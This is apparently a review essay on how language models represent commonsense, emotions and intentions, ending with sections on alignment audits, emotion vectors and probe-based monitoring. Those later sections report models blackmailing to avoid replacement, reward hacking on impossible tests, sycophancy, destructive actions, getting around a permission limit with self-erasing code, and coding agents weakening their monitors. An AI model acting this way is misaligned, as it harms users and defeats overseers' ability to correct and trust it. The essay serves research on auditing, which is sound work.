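The three runs are the same as before, with two changes. First, the noise covers all the text before the relation, which in this example is the whole event rather than just a name. Second, because "live happily ever after" is several tokens long, the researchers scored the answer the model wrote after each restoration instead of the probability of a single word. GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B each rated how similar the answer was to the target, and the average of the two ratings was the layer's score.

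They first compared one fact, that Apple owns Beats Music, with one piece of commonsense. The commonsense prompt was "PersonX can tell PersonY that PersonY is being solipsist and insolent", and its target is that others want them to stop. They also replaced "PersonX" with several real names and kept only the locations that all versions shared, to remove anything specific to one name.

The main experiment used 100 prompts per relation, or 2,300 in total, and recorded the three highest-scoring layers. These were mainly in the front and middle of the model for MLPs, but scattered over most layers for attention. The researchers concluded that commonsense knowledge, unlike factual knowledge, is dispersed across both the MLP and attention layers.

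### Is the knowledge really dispersed?

The MLP results for commonsense are much closer to those for facts than this conclusion suggests. The paper places facts in the front and middle MLP layers, and it finds commonsense mainly in the same layers. The claimed difference therefore depends mostly on the attention results, and the main experiment has no matching set of facts for comparison.

Corrupting a whole event could make any kind of knowledge look dispersed. "Space Needle" is a short name, and the model can identify what it refers to by the last token. In "Alex makes Jordan's coffee", the verb, the object and the owner all affect how Jordan will feel. If noise covers all of them, restoring the hidden state at one token may recover only part of the situation. Researchers could test this with facts whose subjects have equally long descriptions, such as "The observation tower built for the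 1962 World's Fair is in downtown". If these also looked dispersed, the length of the corrupted text would explain the result better than the type of knowledge.

The similarity score can also reward generic answers. A model that has lost the information about the event can still write "to be happy", which is fairly close to living happily ever after. Meng and colleagues subtract the model's result in the corrupted run, but the CKEBench score, as the paper defines it, does not. A layer could therefore score well without restoring anything.

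Recording the top three layers makes this worse, because every prompt has a top three even if all the layers score about the same. If restoring attention in any single layer made almost no difference, small random variations would decide the ranking, and the top layers would be scattered over the whole model. The top attention layers were scattered in this way, so the result fits "attention matters everywhere" and "no single attention layer matters much" equally well.

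They also ran a second test, which they call knowledge recall, on 1,150 facts and 1,150 pieces of commonsense. It measures how much a layer changes the model's prediction by comparing the 50 most likely next tokens before and after the layer:

similarity = (number of tokens in both lists) / (length of the shorter list)

They first state that a similarity near zero means the layer contributes the most. When they discuss the results, they state that it means the layer isn't very helpful. For facts, the similarity was near zero everywhere except in the middle MLP layers. For commonsense, it was near zero only in the front and middle ones. The two readings have opposite implications:

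| Meaning of a similarity near zero | Where facts would be | Where commonsense would be |
|---|---|---|
| The layer contributes a lot | Front and back MLP layers | Front and middle MLP layers |
| The layer contributes little | Middle MLP layers | Back MLP layers |

The paper's conclusion about commonsense depends on the first reading, but agreement with Meng and colleagues about facts depends on the second. For attention, the similarity was near zero in most layers for both commonsense and facts, so this test doesn't distinguish them on either reading.

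### Editing what a model expects

The CKEBench paper also tests whether editing models' weights can change their answers. For each prompt, its method picks the three layers that seem to contribute most and edits the attention and MLP weights there. GPT-4 judged how close the new answers were to the targets. On the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, efficacy (success on the edited prompt) rose from 14.5 before editing to 60.3, compared with 56.8 for PMET, the best existing method. A separate "commonsense" score rose from 7.2 to 41.7, compared with 27.9 for PMET.

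They then removed one component of the method at a time:

| Version of the method | Efficacy | Commonsense score |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60.3 | 41.7 |
| No attention edits | 58.5 | 40.1 |
| No MLP edits | 18.8 | 9.3 |
| No choice of layers for each prompt | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Unedited GPT-J | 14.5 | 7.2 |

The researchers describe attention as crucial for editing commonsense, but leaving it unedited lowered efficacy by only 1.8 points, while leaving the MLPs unedited lowered it by 41.5. Choosing the layers separately for each prompt helped more, particularly on the commonsense score. This is the paper's best evidence that the useful layers vary by prompt, though the layers that are good to edit may not be where the model stores the knowledge.

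It is also unclear what these edits correct. An edit can fix a model's mistake about who is president, but changing its answer about what someone about to marry wants from "to go on a honeymoon" to "live happily ever after" only replaces one sensible answer with another.

*CaseEdit* (Reddy and Kuo, 2025) avoids this problem by choosing unusual targets. In one of its 900 edits, a butter knife is used for tightening screws, as it might be in some households. Reddy and Kuo took household objects and three physical relations from ATOMIC 2020 and had GPT-4o mini invent the unusual uses, properties and places. None of the edits is about intentions, feelings or norms.

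A small Llama model received 50 edits in a row and was tested with multiple-choice questions. With AlphaEdit, a method designed to leave other knowledge unchanged, the model chose the new answer 93% of the time. It scored 87% on questions about related objects that the edit shouldn't affect, such as a chef's knife. With ROME, which Meng and colleagues designed to edit a single MLP layer, the scores were 88% and 82%.

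The edits changed the model's first choice without making it confident, and these scores don't measure confidence. The new answer's probability rose from 0.14 to only 0.37 after one AlphaEdit edit, and fell to 0.29 after 100 edits. Guessing among the five options would give 0.20. An answer with a probability of 0.37 can still rank first if the other four share the rest.

A social version of *CaseEdit* could teach a model that in one office, people take turns making coffee and nobody thanks anyone. Researchers could then check whether the model still predicts gratitude in other offices. This test would be more informative than having it reproduce ATOMIC's wording.

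### Emotions reported by the people who felt them

ATOMIC's workers guessed how an imaginary person would feel. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, used first-person labels instead. Their data came from Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger (2022), in *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories*, who named an emotion and asked each writer to describe an event from their own life that had caused it. For pride, one person wrote "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler", and for fear, another described a housemate coming at them with a knife.

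The writers also rated how they had seen the event at the time. These ratings come from appraisal theories in psychology, in which emotions depend on how people evaluate what happens to them. Troiano and colleagues illustrate this with "the tyrant passed away" and "my dog passed away". Both report a death, but the first writer probably felt relief and the second sadness, because they had different hopes and attachments.

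Each rating runs from 1 to 5 and covers one aspect of the event, such as whether it was pleasant, whether it was sudden, or who caused it. The cobbler got 5 for pleasantness and 1 for other-agency, which is how far somebody else was responsible. The knife attack got 1 for pleasantness and 5 for other-agency. On average, anger was associated with events that others had caused, and guilt with events the writers had caused themselves. Tak and colleagues report 6,800 accounts and 23 appraisals in the dataset, while Troiano and colleagues, who built it, report 6,600 and 21.

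ATOMIC has no ratings like these. It records that Jordan feels grateful for the coffee, but not whether Jordan found it pleasant, expected it or thought Alex had gone to some trouble. With appraisals, a researcher can test whether a model connects a feeling to the reasons for it.

### Finding the layers behind an emotion label

Tak and colleagues tested ten models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Phi and Mistral families. After two solved examples, each model read an account and chose one of 13 labels. Every model chose correctly at least about 40% of the time, compared with roughly 7% for guessing. For each model, the researchers then kept only the accounts it had labelled correctly, which numbered at least 2,700.

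They trained linear probes on each layer to predict the emotion from the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. Accuracy rose through the early layers and leveled off around the middle layers. In the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, it hardly improved after layer 10 of 16. A slightly more complex probe did considerably better in the early layers, so some information about the emotion was already there in a form that linear probes couldn't decode.

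The next experiment patched activations between accounts with different emotions. A transfer succeeded if, for example, hidden states from a sad account made the model answer "sadness" for a happy one. Copying whole hidden states worked from the middle layers onwards, but success in the last layers means little, because the final hidden state determines the answer. Copying attention and MLP outputs separately is more informative. This worked only in a few middle layers, slightly earlier for attention than for the MLPs. In Llama 3.2 1B, copying attention outputs worked best in layers 9 to 11.

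Successful patching shows that the copied information is enough to change the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that showing the model needs a component requires the opposite kind of test. Tak and colleagues ran one by replacing outputs with zeros or random numbers. Accuracy dropped most when they replaced the attention outputs around layer 10, while removing attention in later layers made little difference. When the task was instead to name the first word of the account, the last layers mattered most, so the middle layers are not simply where this model prepares any one-word answer.

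The localization may look sharper than it is. Tak and colleagues patched five neighboring layers at once, nearly a third of the layers in Llama 3.2 1B, and Zhang and Nanda found that patching several layers together produces more pronounced peaks than patching them individually. When Tak and colleagues patched single layers in Llama 3.2 1B, fewer transfers succeeded, but layer 10 still worked best, so at least in this model the peak doesn't depend on the five-layer window.

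The middle layers might also be responding to emotion words rather than to situations. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) tests this with 96 short scenes that contain no emotion words. In one, a table is laid for two, but one plate is untouched and a photo and an urn stand opposite. Probes on six models separated these scenes perfectly from neutral ones. The probes were 1% to 7% worse at telling eight emotions apart in these scenes than in texts with emotion words, and the drop was smaller in the larger models.

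So the models weren't just spotting words like "devastated". But when Keeman copied activations from texts with emotion words into runs on scenes without them, the models became better at naming the scene's emotion, whichever emotion the source text expressed. The copied activations seemed to carry a general signal that something emotional was happening rather than a particular emotion. Keeman tested very few pairs, so this result is only a reason to repeat Tak and colleagues' patching on texts without emotion words.

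### Changing who was responsible

If a model works out emotions from appraisals, changing its representation of an appraisal should change the emotion it predicts. Tak and colleagues trained a linear probe for each appraisal and used the probe's weights as a direction. Since appraisals overlap (pleasant events also tend to be good for one's goals), they removed from each direction whatever it shared with the others. They then added the result, z, to a hidden state h:

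h → h + β × z / (length of z)

Dividing each direction by its length makes them all the same size, and β sets the strength of the steering. A negative β weakens the appraisal. The table shows the main results for the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B, the only model they steered this way.

| Change to the appraisals | What happened to the model's answers |
|---|---|
| More pleasant | More joy and pride |
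| Less pleasant | More sadness, guilt and anger |
| More other-agency | More anger |
| Less other-agency | More guilt |
| More pleasant, less other-agency | More pride, and no joy at all |
| More pleasant, less predictable | Surprise in place of pride |

These shifts mostly match the theory. For example, people feel proud of what they did themselves, so the theory fits a shift from joy to pride when the event became pleasant and not caused by anyone else. In early layers, the same method sometimes had the opposite effect, and pushing towards pleasantness reduced joy and pride. In late layers, it had very little effect.

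Tak and colleagues introduce their paper with a more specific claim, that promoting self-agency turns sadness into guilt. The experiments they describe in detail don't quite show this. They lowered other-agency, which isn't the same as raising self-agency, because an illness or a storm may be nobody's fault. The share of "guilt" answers also rose, but the accounts now labeled "guilt" may not have been labeled "sadness" before.

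A deeper problem is that the appraisal directions may also encode the emotions themselves. In the training data, pleasant events are mostly the ones labeled joy, pride, relief or trust, so a probe for pleasantness can do well by detecting those emotions. If it does, adding its direction would push the model towards "joy" without any reasoning about why the event was good. Tak and colleagues removed the overlap between appraisals, but not between appraisals and emotions. They acknowledge that appraisals may only correlate with emotions in the model, or even result from them.

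Changing the text would help to settle this. *CAREBench* (2026) describes tests that alter the appraisals in a situation and compare how models' and people's emotion ratings change. For negative emotions, changes in the ratings from Claude, GPT and Qwen models correlated moderately to strongly with changes in people's ratings. A Llama model and PsyLLM, a model specialized in psychology, predicted negative emotions reasonably well but responded much less to the altered appraisals. A model can thus predict emotions without tracking the reasons for them, and this could be true of Llama 3.2 1B.

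Another useful check is whether any equally large disturbance has the same effect. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) includes this control in experiments on how models express emotion. Altering randomly chosen units had a negligible effect, while altering the identified units clearly changed the emotion expressed. The specific pattern in the table above also makes a purely random effect unlikely, but the directions could still encode emotions instead of appraisals.

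### What bystanders miss

First-person labels record what the person in the event felt, which ATOMIC's labels can't. One of Troiano and colleagues' writers felt proud of having put together a funeral service for an aunt, but all five people who read the account thought the emotion was sadness. According to *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (2023), the difference comes from their appraisals of the event, because readers who saw it as sad assumed the writer wasn't in control, while pride goes with being in control. ATOMIC's workers would very likely have written "sad" too, and its quality checks would have accepted the answer.

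Such cases don't mean that bystanders are usually wrong. Across 1,200 accounts, readers picked the writer's emotion 50% of the time, but they agreed with one another only 52% of the time, so much of the difficulty comes from choosing among 13 labels. Many mistakes were between close neighbors such as joy and pride. The text may also leave out what a reader needs to identify the emotion. The sentence about the funeral gives no sign of pride, so a model that answers "sadness" has made a reasonable inference.

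The gap may be wider when people aren't writing to describe an emotional event. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people to label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts, and compared these labels with those given by other people and by language models. They measured the match with F1, which combines the share of the author's emotions that readers found with the share of readers' labels that were right, and is 1 for a perfect match. Readers of the same age group, gender and race as the author scored 0.32, other readers 0.28, and language models 0.40. Agreement between participants and outside annotators was also low in the customer service conversations of *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.21.

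Models trained on bystanders' labels have the same limits. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested whether such models could predict speakers' own reports. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models scored about 0.3 for how pleasant the speakers felt and about 0 for how energized they felt. The pleasantness score rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when speakers talked about something personally significant. A probe trained on ATOMIC's reactions may likewise work better for events that matter a great deal to people than for everyday ones, such as having a cup of coffee.

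First-person labels have weaknesses too. The writers in Troiano and colleagues' study started from an emotion and recalled an event to match it, so the events they described may be more typical of that emotion than everyday events are. They could also give only one emotion per event, though someone arranging a funeral may well feel both proud and sad.

Tak and colleagues kept only the accounts that the model answered correctly, which removes much of what makes their labels special. If a model answered "sadness" for the funeral, they left that account out. In the remaining accounts, the writer felt what the model predicted, and in most of these a bystander would probably have expected the same emotion. The localization results therefore cover mainly conventional reactions, much like ATOMIC's.

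The filter made sense for studying how models reach correct answers, but patching doesn't require it. The researchers could have used the model's own answer as the label, even when the writer disagreed. That would show whether a model uses the same layers to answer "sadness" for the funeral as it does for a loss that did make someone sad.

### Dispersed or localized?

The two studies could both be right, because they measured different things.

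| | CKEBench | Tak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Writes a free-text answer for one of 23 relations | Chooses one of 13 emotions |
| How researchers intervene | Add noise to the event, then restore part of the clean run | Copy activations from an account with another emotion |
| Where they look | The tokens of the prompt | Mainly the last token |
| What counts as an effect | Similarity to ATOMIC's answer | A switch to the other account's emotion |
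| Main result | MLPs in the front and middle; attention in most layers | Attention in a few middle layers, followed by MLPs |

A model could use knowledge in many layers to understand an event but pass the result to the last token through only a few. Meng and colleagues found a similar division for facts, where MLPs mattered most at the subject's name and attention mattered most at the end of the prompt. The layers Tak and colleagues identified may be where information about the emotion reaches the last token, rather than where the model computes what the event means to the writer. Choosing from a fixed list may also involve a narrower set of layers than writing a free answer about any of 23 relations.

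Tak and colleagues have much stronger evidence, because several kinds of test identified the same layers and patching gave similar results in ten models. The CKEBench result relies on an ambiguous score and a contradictory recall test, so the apparent conflict is a poor reason to doubt that emotion labels depend on the middle layers or to believe that social knowledge is more dispersed than factual knowledge.

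A fairer comparison would treat both kinds of knowledge alike. Researchers could pair "Alex makes Jordan's coffee, so Jordan feels" with "Alex spills Jordan's coffee, so Jordan feels", and pair the Space Needle with a landmark in another city. They would swap the events or names instead of adding noise, as Zhang and Nanda recommend, and restore one layer at a time at every token. For the coffee, the measure could be the model's preference for one reaction over another:

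d = log P(grateful) − log P(annoyed)

share restored = (d(restored) − d(corrupted)) / (d(clean) − d(corrupted))

If d were 2 after making the coffee, −1 after spilling it and 1 after restoring one hidden state, that state would account for two-thirds of the difference. The same calculation works for "Seattle" and the other city. Because the calculation compares two given answers, a generic reply such as "happy" can't raise the score. If the coffee pairs needed many more layers than the landmark pairs, even with descriptions of similar length, that would support the claim that social knowledge is more dispersed.

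## Safety audits: how well the labels match what auditors need to find

Safety auditors want to know whether a model has hidden aims, misleads people or recognizes that its actions will hurt someone. They seldom need to know which layers it uses to name someone's emotion.

### What auditors ask

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes an alignment audit as a systematic search for hidden aims in a model that appears to behave well. A linear probe can help detect such an aim but can't describe it.

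Auditors also look for deception. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that studies AI risks, tested models for "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Tries to Train AI Not to Deceive Users* that special training made these actions about 30 times rarer, but some serious failures remained. The models also often recognized that they were being tested, which makes their good behavior much weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview has sections on secret keeping and opaque reasoning, two abilities that would help a model hide an aim.

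A model that recognizes an action as harmful may still take it. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. A test of whether Mythos 5 knows the relevant norms would therefore have missed the problem.

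Concealment also does not prove that a model has a hidden aim. *Section 4a*, a summary of Mythos Preview's alignment assessment, describes episodes in which features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active while the model misbehaved. Anthropic was still "fairly confident" that the model was using unwanted means to complete users' tasks, not pursuing goals of its own. OpenAI faced a similar question in October 2026 after its coding agents weakened the systems that monitored them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to probe the agents' internal activations to learn whether the agents had misunderstood the purpose of monitoring or tended to evade it.

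Researchers can test audit methods on models whose hidden behavior they already know. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a Llama model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

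The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best extra tool used another model to write many openings for the target to complete, and raised success to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed hidden states helped with some targets, but none did as well overall as the best tools that used only text. Steering the target towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator could receive accurate clues and still ignore them, mistake them for noise or draw the wrong conclusion. A good probe for social knowledge could fail to help an audit for the same reasons.

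### Three minds in one conversation

Suppose a user with a deadline asks an AI agent to free up space on a shared drive. The agent finds a note from Jordan begging colleagues to keep an old folder, but deletes the folder anyway and reports that everything went well. An auditor could ask about the feelings or intentions of Jordan, the user or the agent.

| Whose mind | What the auditor might ask | What could supply the label |
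|---|---|---|
| Jordan, a person in a text | How will Jordan feel about the deletion? | Onlookers' expectations, as in ATOMIC |
| The user | Did the user want the space at any cost? | The user's own report, or a message written with a known intent, as in Kwon's study |
| The model | Did it represent the deletion as wrong and mean to hide it? | Its later conduct, interventions, or a known aim from training, as in *AuditBench* |

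ATOMIC's examples are all about people described in text. A probe trained on them might respond to the distress in Jordan's plea and wrongly raise an alarm about the agent. It might also miss the deletion, because its intent labels describe what a human would probably want, while the agent may only have a strong tendency to finish tasks. If the agent's report sounds like a helpful colleague's, the probe may predict "to be helpful" because an onlooker would assume that motive.

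The probe may still work, because a model may use the same internal concepts for characters in a story and for its own role as an assistant. A study of emotions by researchers at Anthropic gives evidence of this, but also good reasons for caution.

### How Anthropic found 171 emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for a direction in the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for each of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless".

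1. They had the model write 12 short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbor who wants to install a fence. This gives 1,200 stories per emotion, or 205,200 in total. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to show the emotion through behavior, speech and circumstances.
2. They ran the stories through the model and averaged the hidden states in each one from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
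3. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions, much as Yu and colleagues did for moral foundations.
4. They found the main ways in which hidden states vary in neutral conversations, and removed those patterns from each direction.

Sofroniew and colleagues call the results emotion vectors. They used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model for most of their tests. The vectors responded to situations as well as to emotional words. For example, when a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, raising only the dose from safe to dangerous changed how active the vectors were.

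The vectors differed most between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, and this difference correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of 45 emotion words. Sofroniew and colleagues don't consider this surprising, since a much simpler analysis of the words might give a similar result. The vectors' effects on behavior matter more for an audit.

### Preferences

To measure the model's preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities and asked it to choose between each pair, in both orders. They converted the 4,032 choices into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to rank players by their wins and losses. Openly admitting uncertainty had the highest rating, 2,885, and giving instructions for a mass-casualty attack had the lowest, 521.

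The researchers then measured how active each emotion vector was while the model read about an activity. Activity of the "blissful" vector correlated with the ratings at r = 0.71, and activity of the "hostile" vector at −0.74. Part of this correlation comes from the difference between harmful requests and the rest. The 12 lowest-rated activities were all ones the researchers had classed as unsafe or misaligned. Without them, the values in the paper's table give a correlation of about 0.54 for "blissful". The vector's activity is therefore still related to the model's choices among more ordinary activities, but less strongly than the 0.71 suggests.

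Next, they steered the model while it read half of the activities and let it read the other half without steering. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 vectors, the steering effects closely followed the original correlations (r = 0.85).

However, steering may also have changed how the model interpreted the activities. The strength was 0.5, so the added vector was half as long as a typical hidden state. Under "blissful" steering at 0.3, the model described defrauding elderly people as "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, its description no longer mentioned fraud and was about brightening someone's day. A higher rating at 0.5 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model had come to prefer fraud.

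### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

The tests of misconduct used much weaker steering. In one, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from emails that the company will soon replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the released version recognized the test too readily to attempt blackmail.

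They also studied reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the tests for a task without doing what the task requires. They gave the model seven coding tasks whose tests no legitimate solution could pass. In one, the model had to sum a list of numbers impossibly fast. It could cheat by checking a few entries and then using a formula that works only for evenly spaced numbers. The table shows how steering at a strength of 0.05 changed the model's behavior in one blackmail scenario and on the list task.

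| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Increasing the steering strength on the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1 raised cheating from about 5% to 70% across all seven coding tasks. The same change on the "calm" vector lowered it from about 65% to 10%.

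An auditor reading the text wouldn't always notice what had changed. When "calm" was reduced, the model wrote in capitals and asked itself whether it was supposed to cheat, but when "desperate" was increased, its reasoning in the published example stayed composed while it cheated. Hidden states can therefore contain information about the causes of misconduct that the transcript doesn't show.

The effects of steering with other emotions didn't follow a simple pattern. Increasing either "happy" or "sad" lowered the blackmail rate. Increasing "angry" slightly raised it, but a large increase made the model tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail, apparently because it made the model less hesitant. These differences make it unlikely that steering just disrupted the model in some general way.

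Effects on sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) make it harder to recommend any one emotion. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, while reducing them made it less sycophantic but harsher. In one test, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future. The unsteered model suggested this was coincidence and offered ways to check. With "loving" at +0.1, it encouraged the user not to fear their gift, and with "calm" at −0.1, it told them they were having a mental breakdown. So a developer who added "calm" to prevent cheating could end up with a model that flatters its users.

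These results are good evidence that concepts extracted from stories about people can affect a model's own behavior. They don't show how much the concepts contribute when nobody steers the model. The "desperate" vector was more active in versions of the blackmail scenario that produced more blackmail, but Sofroniew and colleagues compared only six versions.

### Whose emotion is it?

The emotion vectors also respond to the emotions of characters other than the assistant. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector became much more active when the model read an email in which Kyle begged someone to keep the affair private, long before the model considered blackmail. In another conversation, the "guilty" vector was active while the model wrote a monologue for a fictional AI with goals of its own. A monitor that measured only these vectors' activity could mistake a character's desperation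 or guilt for the model's.

Sofroniew and colleagues did find a partial separation. They had a model write conversations between a person and an AI assistant, each assigned a random emotion, and computed one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other party's. The two sets were nearly at right angles. But the current speaker's vectors were almost the same whether the person or the assistant was speaking, and renaming the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2" made little difference.

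This resembles ATOMIC's distinction between xReact and oReact, but ATOMIC assigns reactions by who acted rather than who is speaking. If Alex spills Jordan's coffee, Alex's embarrassment belongs under xReact whoever is speaking. The model would represent Jordan's annoyance with the current-speaker vector while Jordan complains and with the other-speaker vector while Alex apologizes. A probe trained on ATOMIC's relations might learn who acted, who is speaking or who comes first in the sentence. Researchers would have to vary these separately to find out which.

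The other-speaker vectors also seem to include a response to the other person's emotion. The vector for the other speaker being angry was most similar to the current-speaker vectors for "sorry" (a cosine of 0.36) and "guilty" (0.34), and when Sofroniew and colleagues added it, the model apologized. This is useful social knowledge, but it means an auditor couldn't treat the vector as a record of only what the other person feels.

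An audit for hidden aims would ideally find a state that persists even when the model isn't expressing it. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a persistent emotional state by training a classifier on dialogues whose speakers hid their emotion or talked about something else. The classifier identified the hidden emotion 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But the ordinary documents that activated it most strongly had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A persistent state may still exist in a form this method can't detect.

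Sofroniew and colleagues also computed vectors from dialogues in which someone conceals a strong emotion. The vector for concealed anger responded to phrases such as "I am not angry", and it was active as the model drafted its politely worded blackmail email. However, adding vectors for concealed emotions had little effect on blackmail rates, and the researchers concluded that these vectors represent the act of deflecting an emotion, not an underlying emotion.

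### Emotions or situations?

Another interpretation is that the vectors represent situations, such as having few options left or acting under observation, rather than emotions. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, points out that Sofroniew and colleagues chose the emotion words in advance, so their method was bound to find whatever correlates with those words. People describe such situations in emotional language, so an emotion vector would partly capture them.

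Peiris's evidence comes from Mythos Preview. In tests of destructive actions, adding vectors for positive emotions made the model more destructive, and adding vectors for negative ones made it less so. Yet in tasks the model couldn't complete, the vector for desperation, a negative emotion, became more active before it cheated. Vectors for paranoia, an emotion, and perfectionism, a personality trait, had the same effect on destructive actions. Peiris suggests that both put the model into a situation that calls for care.

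This explanation is plausible, but the argument against emotions is weaker than Peiris suggests. Different negative emotions can have different effects, as the blackmail tests showed. Peiris also writes that adding "desperate" changed the model's tone but not its behavior, but Sofroniew and colleagues found that it made the model cheat far more, sometimes with no change in tone. And "situation" is such a broad category that it could explain almost any result.

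Peiris proposes a useful test based on two episodes of deception by Mythos Preview. In one, the model used self-erasing code to get around a permission limit. In the other, it widened a confidence interval to make its answer look less suspicious. Anthropic analyzed these episodes with sparse autoencoders and text descriptions of the hidden states, but reported no results for emotion vectors. If the emotion vectors were inactive while features for concealment were active, a monitor based on emotions would have missed the deception.

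The same doubt applies to a probe trained on ATOMIC's reactions. A direction for "ashamed" might instead represent that someone else has found out about a mistake. Shame and discovery go together in most everyday events, so the probe would score well. But it would fail on a model that had successfully hidden its mistake, which is the case an auditor most needs to catch.

### Labels from a model and labels from a crowd

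ATOMIC's workers read an event and wrote down a likely feeling. Sonnet 4.5 started with a feeling and wrote a story to fit it, much as Troiano and colleagues' participants started with an emotion and recalled an event. Starting with the label makes it easy to balance the examples. Every emotion had the same 100 topics, so the topic alone couldn't reveal the emotion, whereas the verb in an ATOMIC event often can.

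Model-written stories also cost far less than crowd work, but their labels don't record disagreement between readers. Each of the 205,200 stories is labeled with the emotion named in its prompt, whether or not readers would recognize it. Sofroniew and colleagues read ten randomly chosen stories for each of 30 emotions, or about 0.15% of the total. They don't report how often independent readers chose the same emotion.

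Using the model's own stories makes sense for finding its concept of desperation, since its own concept is the one that might influence its behavior, but it is a poor way to check whether that concept matches people's. If Sonnet 4.5 had an odd idea of gratitude, its stories would reflect that idea, and the vector would still separate gratitude stories from the others just as well.

Crowd-written labels can provide this check. Researchers could compute the "grateful" vector from the model's stories and test whether it is more active for ATOMIC events that workers expected to leave someone grateful. A mismatch could come from the model or from the outlook of the mostly American workers, so researchers would need to investigate it. Accounts by people who felt the emotions themselves would be a better test, but there are far fewer of them.

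### Why most alerts would be wrong

Suppose that a probe detects a harmful intention in 90% of the conversations that contain it, and raises a false alarm in 5% of those that don't. If the intention is present in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, the results for 100,000 conversations would be:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Intention present (100 conversations) | 90 | 10 |
| Intention absent (99,900 conversations) | 4,995 | 94,905 |

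Only 90 of the 5,085 alerts are right, or 1.8%. If r is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the share of conversations with the intention, then:

share of alerts that are right = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

In a typical experiment, where half of the test examples contain the intention, about 95% of the same probe's alerts would be correct. The probe is equally good in both cases, but real conversations contain far more harmless examples that can trigger false alerts.

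At the lower rate, half of the alerts would be correct only if the false-alarm rate fell from 5% to about 0.09%. A second check with the same error rates would raise the share of correct alerts from 1.8% to about 24%, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to the probe's. Two probes trained on ATOMIC would probably share many mistakes, such as raising an alarm when a character in a text is angry.

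A probe used in a safety audit would need a second stage to review what it flags, as Anthropic's search of Claude's transcripts suggests. Anthropic was looking for incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be simulations. A first scan for signs such as web addresses flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed them and found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, but no others of similar or worse severity. The first scan didn't look for intentions, so these numbers don't measure how often a probe would raise false alarms.

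Such rare cases can matter a lot. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Alerts that are mostly wrong can therefore be worth having if someone is able to check them. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* states that a flag means an agent's actions need review and doesn't establish that the agent disobeyed its instructions.

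### Where the graphs fit into an audit

Some of ATOMIC's and Social Chemistry's labels come close to what auditors need, while other audit questions have no counterpart in either.

| Audit question | Closest label | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model have a hidden aim? | xIntent | The label gives a person's likely motive for one event |
| Is it trying to make someone believe something false? | None | Neither collection labels beliefs |
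| Does it recognize that someone will suffer? | oReact and oEffect | The label can't show whether this changes what the model does |
| Does it recognize that an act is forbidden? | Social judgment, cultural pressure and legality | An agent's rules are often specific instructions and permissions |
| Does it realize that it is in a test? | None | ATOMIC's people aren't in tests |

The graphs are best suited to checking for missing knowledge. After the agent deletes Jordan's folder, an auditor could test whether the model distinguishes a folder someone needs from an abandoned one, and whether it expects Jordan to be upset only in the first case. If it doesn't, ignorance plausibly explains the deletion; otherwise, the auditor can look for other explanations, as Anthropic had to with Mythos 5. Current models will probably pass most simple tests like this, so a failure would be particularly informative.

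ATOMIC's events can serve as a control set. An auditor with a probe for deception could run it on the 24,313 events after removing those that involve deception. If the probe flagged about 1,200 of the remaining events (5% of the original number), reading them might show that it responds to embarrassment or secrecy in general. The false-alarm rate wouldn't carry over to real use, because short phrases about PersonX are very different from an agent's working notes.

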